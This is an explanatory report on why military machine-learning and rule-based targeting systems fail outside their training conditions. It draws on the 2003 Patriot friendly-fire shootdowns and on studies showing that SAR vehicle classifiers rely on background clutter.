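# Why military AI systems fail in conditions they were not trained on

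## What military AI learns from, and what data is missing

A machine-learning model is software that gets its rules by fitting a mathematical function to example data, rather than from a programmer who writes them out. Armed forces use these models to find vehicles in drone and satellite images, identify radars by their signals, guide drones after jamming cuts off the pilot, and propose targets or plans to commanders.

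These models tend to work well on material that resembles their training data, the labelled examples or simulated experience they learn from. Such data is hard to get for war. Before a conflict, the data an army can collect is mostly from its own equipment, foreign equipment in peacetime, old wars or simulators, and an enemy has good reason to look different from that data once fighting starts.

### How a classifier learns

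The usual starting point is a classifier, a model that assigns an input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. To build one, people first look at thousands of images and label what each contains. In *The Battle with Data*, an introduction to the subject, US Marine Corps officer Whitty (2022) notes that a person probably labelled every stop sign from which the first road-sign readers learned. Labels on that scale seldom exist for the sensor data that armies care about.

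The model itself is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the function receives an image and returns an answer, and a second function, the loss, measures how far that answer lies from the human label. The training procedure then nudges every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation by a former Finnish naval officer, gives the standard rule:

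θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size. The model can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error on the supplied examples, because the rule has no term for tanks or radars.

Developers keep some labelled examples out of training and use them to test the model afterwards. Statistical theory supports this practice. For a model of a given complexity, it sets an upper limit on the gap between the error on training data and the error on new data, and this limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. But the theory assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, with the same mixture of objects, sensors and conditions. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), a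 technical paper on detecting unfamiliar data, states that this assumption rarely holds in practice. A million more photographs of clean, parked vehicles would improve the guarantee for such vehicles but would provide none for a vehicle under camouflage netting.

### Why an unknown object still gets a known name

Before naming anything, a classifier computes a score z for each class on its list. It then turns the scores into confidences with this formula:

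p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add to 1. Suppose a model with three classes classifies a tank like those in its training data, then an engineering vehicle of a type absent from that data. The example below applies this calculation to invented scores.

| | Tank | Truck | Missile launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tank: scores | 4 | 1 | 0 |
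| Familiar tank: confidences | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Unknown vehicle: scores | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Unknown vehicle: confidences | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |

For the familiar tank, the exponentials of the scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing 54.6 by their sum gives 0.936. For the unknown vehicle, the exponentials are much smaller, about 0.368, 0.018 and 0.007, but dividing 0.368 by their sum also gives 0.936. The result depends only on the differences between the scores, so it doesn't show that all three were low, which might have served as a warning.

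A model of this sort is a closed-set classifier, which assigns every input to one of the classes it learned and has no output for "none of these". If three classes had equal scores, each would get a confidence of 33%, and software that reports the top class would still print a name. An operator could discard every answer below a threshold of, say, 80%, which would catch the three-way tie but still pass the engineering vehicle as a tank. Catching that error requires a separate check for inputs unlike the training data, called unfamiliar-input detection or out-of-distribution detection. Inspecting the raw scores would have worked in this example, but real networks sometimes give high raw scores to strange inputs too.

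A model's confidence is a number it outputs with each answer. Developers can adjust this number so that answers given at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, but they do this using the data they have, and the adjustment carries over only to conditions like those in that data.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions a system was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. If X is the input and Y the correct label, the joint distribution P(X, Y) in the field differs from the one in training. The two distributions can differ in several ways, and the remedy depends on the type of difference.

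In the mildest form of distribution shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of a label given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The pixels differ, but the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog", just as a tank in snow is still a tank.

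Sometimes each class looks the same as before and only its frequency changes. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays taken in summer, when the disease is rare, and is then used in winter. The same kind of change can make most of a military detector's alarms false. Suppose a detector flags 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. On a data set in which half the vehicles are launchers, about 95% of its alarms are correct. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, 10,000 vehicles yield 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% are correct, even though the detector is as good as before at telling launchers from other vehicles. An analyst who knows the new frequencies can correct for them, but in war they may be unknown.

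The meaning of a feature can change too. If an army starts moving ammunition in civilian lorries, or drives captured enemy vehicles, the same image now needs a different label. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental study, concludes that coping with this inevitably requires further learning, possibly from new labelled examples. No number of unlabelled images would help, because the images may look exactly as they did before.

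Finally, a system may encounter classes that were absent from its training data. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* follows the usual division of these into "far" classes, which are very different from everything in training, and "near" classes, which resemble a known class. It reports that near classes are generally harder to detect. This is a problem for armies because a new weapon is often a variant of an old one. For example, a system that should easily flag a fishing boat among tanks may well mistake a tank with a new turret for the old model.

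Terms for the types of distribution shift are not standardized. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls an added class "label shift", while the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls it "concept shift". So when a developer reports that a system withstands distribution shift, it helps to know what changed in the test.

### Shortcuts and over-reliance

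A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to the object. Suppose every picture of a tank comes from a sandy test range and every picture of a truck from a paved depot. A model can then identify tanks in the training data as well by the sand as by the turret, and the sand is probably easier to learn. If the test images come from the same two places, the model will score very well, and the fault will not show until it mistakes a truck on sand for a tank.

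Models can use shortcuts even on widely used tests. Vasankari cites recent work on medical benchmarks in which language models kept giving correct answers after researchers removed the images the questions were about, so the models must have been using something other than the images.

Human checking is the obvious safeguard, but operators can over-rely on a machine, accepting its output without the checking that its real accuracy calls for. Vasankari sees this as nearly inherent, because commanders field only systems that seem highly reliable, and an operator who has watched a system succeed day after day has little reason to question it, especially under time pressure. Questioning every decision cancels the machine's speed advantage, but an operator who questions nothing is there mainly to take the blame. Vasankari proposes that operators ask whether they have information the system lacks,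 instead of second-guessing each decision. The argument is conceptual and is not based on experiments. The approach also requires operators to know what was missing from the model's training data so they can cover its blind spots, and they rarely get that information.

### Why the examples are missing

Civilian AI was developed on data that people share willingly. Tom Stefanick, a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, contrasts this with military data in Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn’t swept the military*. Billions of internet users post pictures and add captions, hashtags and locations, labelling the data for free. They get free services in return, and in the vast majority of cases nobody tries to corrupt the data. An army has to build special sensors and pay people to collect and label what they record. The data it wants most, on enemy systems and behaviour, comes from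 adversaries who try to hide it or plant false data.

Stefanick acknowledges that learned models do well where sensors collect a lot of data and the other side interferes little, as with satellite images of farming, construction or shipbuilding. He argues that military autonomous vehicles succeeded early because engineers designed their control algorithms by hand, using data that an enemy could not easily deny or distort. He also rejects the idea that classification was hiding a revolution, since defence programmes advertise their successes to attract staff and money. His main claim about adoption is out of date, as armies now buy and use AI on a large scale. His argument about data does not depend on that claim, because adversaries can still interfere with data however widely AI is used.

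An adversary may need to change very little to spoil the data a model learns from. Whitty suggests that a new shade of paint on an aircraft, or a slight change to its radio-frequency signature, could make earlier observations less useful to an enemy's model. He offers no trial of this, so the size of the effect is unknown. He advises American forces to log every occasion on which an opponent could have observed a piece of equipment, hide critical items until battle, and vary the rest. Any competent opponent can do the same, and many already keep wartime reserve modes, which are ways of operating a radar that stay secret until war. Vasankari describes an older trick in which jamming aircraft gradually raise the background noise before an air attack. This raises the surveillance radars' detection thresholds, so the attackers get closer before they are detected. A model trained on recordings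 from those weeks would treat the added noise as normal, as the attacker intended.

Wars are also rare, and some armies have no recent one to learn from. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. In some of them, Chinese military writers worry that their country lacks the combat data to train intelligent weapons because it has fought no war in over four decades. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real combat, so a system may behave differently in battle than it did in training. Simulations take time and money. Even a war might not solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label battle data credibly.

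The complaint about combat data comes from a handful of the 59 articles, mainly a 2022 article by Li Bo-xia and three co-authors. Bresnick warns that the writers may not know the true state of classified programmes and may censor themselves. But self-censorship would tend to hide weaknesses, so their admissions deserve some weight.

These writers propose simulated data, methods that learn from small samples, and help from commercial firms. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR) in the United States, argues that simulation would both train soldiers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) who have never fought and supply data for a future "command brain". It is doubtful that a simulator written by people without combat experience can stand in for combat. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind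 Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) argues that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders, which, if true, would bias the PLA's records before any enemy tampered with them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA was seeking AI in every domain. These requests are not evidence that the PLA has found the data to train such systems.

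Equipment can look different through another sensor even when nobody hides it. The article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental US Air Force target recognition program. The program had learned to find a surface-to-surface missile in images from one sensor, which viewed it at an oblique angle, and it did badly on images from another. It was right about 25% of the time, although it was believed to be right 90% of the time. Military Times quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, as saying, "It was confidently wrong." The public account does not give the number of images or the test design, so the figures are best read as an anecdote from a well-placed witness.

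### Records that nobody keeps

Armies also lose a great deal of data that they once had. Vasankari, whose dissertation is mainly about this problem, argues that the "data ecosystem", meaning everything needed to collect, label, store, share and reuse data, limits military AI more than algorithms do. Secrecy rules split data between classification levels, and the most sensitive systems have no connection to the internet. Commanders may even prefer to keep data fragmented, because a spy who steals one part learns little. Only people with the right clearance and expertise can label the data, and they have other work. Most data is used for one immediate purpose and then lost, along with the judgement of the operator who interpreted it. Vasankari heard on a visit in 2025 that even in Ukraine there was no coordinated effort to use the video from drone pilots' stations. In China, two writers at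 the Dalian Naval Academy complain, in an article on naval gunnery that Bresnick cites, that some military data exists only on paper.

Vasankari's own experiment shows how this affects a model. The Finnish Navy supplied 1,299 side-scan sonar images of the Baltic seabed, which experts had sorted into mines, mine-like contacts, rocks and wrecks. A post-processing system had lowered the images' resolution and recorded the objects' positions only roughly. Vasankari and his colleagues tried several kinds of model, then combined the best ones, using an extra network to set the weight of each. After they merged the categories for mines and mine-like contacts, the best combination classified 73.29% of the images correctly. Vasankari judged this too unreliable for operational use.

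That result alone does not prove that data is the main constraint. The team never repeated the experiment with more or sharper images, and a better way of combining models did raise the score, so algorithms also mattered. The wider claim rests on reviews of other fields with similar findings. One of them, which Vasankari wrote with a NATO research group, covered 20 applications of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error toward a numerical reward) to defence decisions. Nearly all relied on simulators that their developers had built for the purpose, and none had entered service.

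Modern models need fewer labeled military examples because developers now take a large model that has already learned from general images and adjust it with a small military data set. Every company that Vasankari met in Ukraine working on automatic tracking and engagement adapted existing vision models. But the military examples still have to show what the system must recognize, and for a hidden weapon there may be none.

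### Four kinds of gap

The missing data falls into four groups, which differ mainly in what an army could do about them before a war.

| Gap | Example | Usual form of shift | Can peacetime work fill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never observed | A weapon or radar mode kept secret until war | New classes | Only by simulation or inference |
| Observed only in peacetime | Crews on exercise, ships on routine patrol | Changed inputs, frequencies and meanings | In part, through harder exercises |
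| Observed from the wrong sensor or place | A missile seen at one angle and then another | Changed inputs | Often, with money and access |
| Observed but since changed | A repainted vehicle, a reprogrammed radar | Changed inputs or meanings | Only after someone notices the change |

The better record-keeping Vasankari wants would help most when the available data come from the wrong sensor or place, since another unit or an ally may already have the right images. For allies, he proposes federated learning, in which each country trains a shared model on its own secret data and shares only the changes to the model. Good records would also shorten the delay after an enemy changes its equipment, but they can't help with a signal that no friendly receiver has ever picked up.

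The lack of wartime data is the easiest gap to overlook, because counting examples does not reveal it. An army may hold years of recordings of an enemy's air-defence radars, but none from when the radar crews believed they were under attack.

Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a 2021 report on data and autonomous systems for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls the failure modes of such systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That is probably right about individual failures, since nobody can predict which vehicle a model will misidentify, or when. Gaps in the training data are easier to foresee. Before deployment, a developer can list the sensors, seasons, places and enemy systems that the data left out, and give the list to the people who must decide when to doubt the system.

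## The Patriot air defence system in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system, which entered service in 1984, identified objects in the sky using rules that engineers had written, rather than rules learned from data. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Each time, the software had reported an enemy missile that did not exist. The rules suited a different kind of war, and the system's operators did not know the conditions in which the rules would fail.

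### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar follows each object it detects, and the record of the object's movement is called a track. The computer compares the track with stored criteria for different threats, such as ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the measurements the software used.

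The software also used Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. In simplified form, the rule for a type of missile sets a range for each measurement, and the software labels a track as that type if its measurements all fall within those ranges and no reply comes back. Wider ranges cover more types of missile but also more aircraft.

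After Patriot classified an object, its operating mode determined the operator's role in firing. Hawley (2017), who had worked on Patriot as a US Army engineering psychologist since the late 1970s, describes the two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system would not fire until an operator authorized it. In automatic mode, it would fire unless an operator stopped it, though the operator could still abort the missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew could influence the process.

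A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Near-total automation made sense for Safeguard because a nuclear attack would leave little time and justify great risks. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where the computer was more likely to misidentify a track. The Army's original guidance therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles too quickly for people to control each step. According to Hawley, the Army trusted the automatic mode too much after that war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

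### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

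A Royal Air Force inquiry found that the Patriot system's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide (British Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

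Several other safeguards failed that night. An encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the misclassification, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the other traffic. Their training had focused on generic threats and included little about Iraqi weapons or false alarms.

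Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army review of how the programme had handled human performance, gives a figure of under ten seconds. According to The Cove, three minutes passed between classification and impact. The figures may measure different intervals, but none leaves a crew much time to investigate a track by radio relay.

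US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. Its investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful for prevention because transponders will sometimes fail, and a rule that classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile when its transponder doesn't respond needs other checks.

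### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, a Central Command spokesman said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the incident as a narrow escape for the pilot because the battery was preparing to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes it as an attack on a battery believed to be the enemy's. Both accounts may be right, in which case the battery and the pilot were each targeting friendly forces.

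After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley reports that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, where there was no ballistic missile, and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

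Central Command's account differs. Central Command found that one battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). A battery nearer the front then also reported a missile. The reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The official summary did not explain how a jet could look like a much faster missile. The false track Hawley describes would explain it, and he had studied the inquiry documents, but he published that version fourteen years later. In his own 2007 review, he said only that the system had misclassified the jet.

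On either account, the safeguards gave less protection than they seemed to. Putting launchers on standby added a human step, but it also meant that an order to prepare the launchers made them fire. If Central Command is right, the operators treated agreement between two batteries as confirmation, although two radars of the same design may well make the same mistake.

### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

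In Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, and it did this well. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine engagements of Iraqi missiles successful and the ninth probably so. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,600 to 1 (the Board gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1).

The Patriot's designers had prepared for a much more hostile environment than the one it faced in Iraq. A U.S. Army manual describes a battalion with up to 192 missiles ready to fire against large numbers of attacking aircraft. The Defense Science Board wrote that heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic operation that crews used in Iraq. It concluded that this way of operating, along with the displays and software, was poorly suited to the conditions there.

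The mismatch changes what a missing IFF reply means. Suppose friendly aircraft fail to reply one time in twenty and enemy missiles never reply. The failure rate and the heavy attack in this table are hypothetical, but the figures for missiles and flights in Iraq come from the Board.

| | Heavy attack | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 100 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 100 | 41,000 |
| Friendly flights that do not reply | 5 | 2,050 |
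| Share of silent tracks that are missiles | 95% | 0.4% |

A silent track is almost certainly a missile in the heavy attack but almost certainly a friendly aircraft in Iraq, although the radio works equally well in both cases. For an alarm in Iraq to have even a 50% chance of being right, the flight criteria would have to rule out all but nine of the 2,050 silent friendly flights, which very broad criteria are unlikely to do. Only the frequency of each class changes in this type of distribution shift, and it can make a written rule fail as easily as a learned one.

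The system destroyed about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but sorties are a rough measure of exposure because some flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error each time could lead to a shootdown. According to Hawley's 2007 review, two of the system's eleven engagements, or 18%, were wrong. The system engaged a supposed anti-radiation missile only once, and that engagement destroyed the Tornado.

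### What the crews did not know

The Army had evidence of these weaknesses before the war. Hawley's review found that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks, but the information never reached crew training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, and nobody tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the poor IFF performance seen in many exercises. An Army lessons-learned briefing obtained by Government Executive rated electronic means of identifying aircraft as having "low reliability" (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

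Crews had little chance of recognising false tracks on their own. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper on air defence units, reports that crews had minimal knowledge of the data tables that set up a Patriot system, or of how those tables affected the air battle. It adds that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about the anomalies they encountered. A crew might therefore mistake a false track for a real one even if another site had already seen a similar anomaly.

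Crews relied too heavily on the system because of how they learned their job. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The Army's own inquiry criticized training for drilling routines at the expense of judgement. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some stake in this explanation, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control.

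The U.S. Army's changes included satellite radios for battalion headquarters and software that better identified and classified objects, according to its statement on the inquiries, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Trainers added incidents like those in Iraq to the training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But when the Army tested a major software update in 2006, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent", partly because the test crews were poorly prepared. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

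### Rules that people can read

After the Tornado was lost, investigators could identify a specific fault in the rules: the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. An engineer can find those criteria in the software, narrow them, and work out which flight paths will still meet them. The effects still need testing, but everyone can see what was changed.

In a learned classifier, the rule for distinguishing a missile from an aircraft is spread over all the parameters, many of which also affect other classes, so engineers cannot correct it by editing a single line. They could collect examples of aircraft descending without an IFF reply and retrain the model. They would then have to test whether it had learned the intended distinction or a shortcut, and whether it had become worse at recognizing real missiles. They could learn little from the parameters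 about which other friendly flights it might still misclassify.

Written rules do have this advantage, but it is easy to exaggerate. Engineers could have read Patriot's criteria before the war, yet the criteria stayed broad. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, no single faulty rule explains its loss. Radar interference, a launcher setting, an ambiguous order and a missile's seeker combined in a way nobody had foreseen.

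Narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to own, might have missed one it had bought in secret. The broad criteria were a way of coping with missing data about the enemy, but they shifted the risk to friendly pilots. Designers of a learned model would face the same choice, although the model might be better at separating friendly aircraft from enemy weapons, since an army can record its own aircraft in great numbers. Those recordings would help only if they included aircraft with broken transponders, flying the routes that pilots use in war.

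### Comparing human and machine error

People also make fatal mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, so it would be unfair to compare a machine with a perfect crew. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one, forcing its crew to eject. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, oversights and the commanding officer's poor grasp of the situation. Rushed training and failed equipment also contributed, much as they had in Kuwait.

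Putting a person in charge of the final decision is therefore not enough. CNA (2018), a US research organization that analyses military operations, concluded this from recent battlefield experience in a study of how to protect civilians from autonomous weapons. It is more useful to compare how often each arrangement of people and machines makes mistakes under the same conditions, including how often it lets a real missile through.

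There is no comparison of Patriot's error rate in 2003 with that of crews working by hand. Two shootdowns are too few to estimate a rate, and no manual crews faced the same traffic. After Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force required its own approval for every launch. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the new rule was never tested against them. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such approval to be practical.

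## Recognising military vehicles in radar images

Because nobody can read a learned image classifier's rule the way investigators read Patriot's, researchers hide part of an image and measure how often the classifier still gives the right answer. They have used this test extensively on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a moving radar that combines many echoes into an image of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. Classifiers that score about 99% on the standard SAR test get much of that score from the ground around the vehicles, and similar classifiers do badly when the ground or viewing angle is new.

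### What a vehicle looks like to radar

A SAR image records how strongly each patch of ground reflects radar waves back to the sensor. It has no colour and shows little of a vehicle's outline. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points, many of them at corners that send the waves straight back. A dark shadow extends from the cluster on the side away from the radar, where the tank blocked the waves. The rest of the image is clutter, the speckled return from grass, soil or trees.

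The picture changes with the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor looks down at its target. On flat ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan δ, where δ is the depression angle. The top of the object is also closer to the radar than its base, so it appears shifted towards the radar by about h × tan δ. Radar engineers call this shift layover. For a vehicle 2.5 metres tall, the formulas give these lengths:

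| Depression angle | Shadow | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

Even a small turn of the vehicle can change which parts reflect radar most strongly, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a review of the field by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025). Moving parts, different equipment, camouflage and nearby obstacles also change the image. As a result, images of one vehicle type vary more, and different types become harder to tell apart.

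### The two main data sets

Most research on this problem uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a data set that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released in the 1990s. It covers ten vehicle types, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image has a vehicle at its centre and a resolution of about 30 centimetres. In the usual test, a model trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and classifies 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. That change lengthens the shadow of a 2.5-metre-tall vehicle by only about a metre.

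The problems with MSTAR are well known. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) notes that developers know the test images in advance and that methods can score well even when the target is absent from the scene. It also counts more than 17 versions of the ordinary test and more than 33 of the harder ones, so results are difficult to compare.

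A team at China's National University of Defense Technology spent nearly two years building a larger data set to replace it (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *ATRNet-STAR*). A drone carried a radar over 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special-purpose vehicle, viewing them at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The vehicles stood in a city, a factory, a wood, an area of sandstone and an area of bare soil. The advertised total of 194,324 images includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 distinct images.

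Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers on these images. When they split the images at random, so that training and test conditions matched, the best classifier scored 96.4%. When they trained the classifiers on the two open scenes and tested them on the city, factory and wood, scores ranged from 12.9% to 33.6%. The best score was 43.1% when they trained at 15 degrees and tested at the steeper angles, and 29.0% when the training images showed the vehicles from only a sixth of the directions around them. Changing the radar frequency band lowered the best score much less, to 89.2%.

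### Hiding the vehicle

A low score on new ground does not show which parts of the image a model used on the old ground. Shaya's *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tested this by training a modern image network, ConvNeXt-Small, on different parts of the picture. One version used the whole image, another used the image with a square over the vehicle blanked out, and a third used only the contents of that square. Each version had the same masking in training and testing. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs of each experiment.

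| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle hidden | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Surroundings hidden | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR radar images, a blank square 96 pixels wide hid the vehicle and left only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. A square 64 pixels wide exposed more of the grass near the vehicle but raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the clues were spread through the grass and not just next to the vehicle.

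The 63.3% score on ATRNet-STAR is about 25 times the rate of random guessing. The vehicles are not centred in these images, so their positions could have helped identify them, but a network given only the position of the mask scored 5.2%. Shadows are a more serious problem, because the square hiding each vehicle was less than twice as wide as a typical vehicle's bounding box, and a three-metre-tall truck viewed at 15 degrees casts an 11-metre shadow. Some of the 63.3% may therefore come from the vehicles' shadows. This is less of a concern for MSTAR, where hiding more of the area around the vehicle barely lowered the score.

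The network therefore uses the surroundings as a shortcut, which does no harm while the ground stays the same. For the new-scene test, the network trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and scored 96.8% on new images from them. It scored 22.8% on images from the city, factory and wood. Hiding the surroundings raised this to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors.

However, hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. This may be partly because the square still contained a good deal of ground, since a typical vehicle's bounding box filled less than a third of it. The vehicles themselves also looked different, and removing the background completely would not have changed that. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and roadside trees can block the radar's view of a vehicle, and that layover from nearby trees can add reflections on top of it.

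### A warning from 2004

Researchers have known about the MSTAR shortcut for over twenty years, since well before deep networks took over the field. Shaya traces the finding to a 2004 paper by Schumacher and Rosenbach and a 2005 paper by Schumacher and Schiller. They showed that several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting clutter that was the same in the training and test images, and they warned against extrapolating those scores to real conditions. Yet Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of studies on SAR target recognition still rely on MSTAR. It remained attractive because it had a fairly even number of images per vehicle, included the raw radar data and allowed comparison with earlier work.

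Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, examined why grass should reveal the type of vehicle. All the scenes were flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of vegetation affect how it reflects radar. The ratio of the vehicle's brightness to that of the background clutter differed between vehicle types, and was nearly the same in the training and test images for each type. A model could therefore do well on the test images by learning this ratio, without learning much about the vehicle.

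They measured how much each region contributed with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Here the players are the clutter (C), the vehicle (V) and the shadow (S), and v is the model's score for the correct answer when it sees only the listed regions. The clutter's contribution is:

φ(C) = 1/3 [v(C) − v(∅)] + 1/6 [v(C,V) − v(V)] + 1/6 [v(C,S) − v(S)] + 1/3 [v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)]

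Each bracket measures how much the score rises when the clutter is added to some combination of the other regions, and the weights average over every order in which the regions could be added. Across eight models, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. The model with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, relied on clutter most, with clutter contributing 50% and the vehicle 27%. Choosing a model by its accuracy on MSTAR could therefore mean choosing the one that depends most on clutter.

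Li and colleagues then varied the brightness ratio at random during training, so that it no longer identified the vehicle. This reduced the contribution of clutter, but the larger models still used the clutter's texture as a shortcut.

### Pretraining on radar images

SARATR-X relied on the background more than ConvNeXt did, even though it was pretrained on radar images and ConvNeXt on ordinary photographs. Its pretraining task was to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images. In Shaya's tests with the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points above ConvNeXt, although the two were almost equal on whole images. On new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8%.

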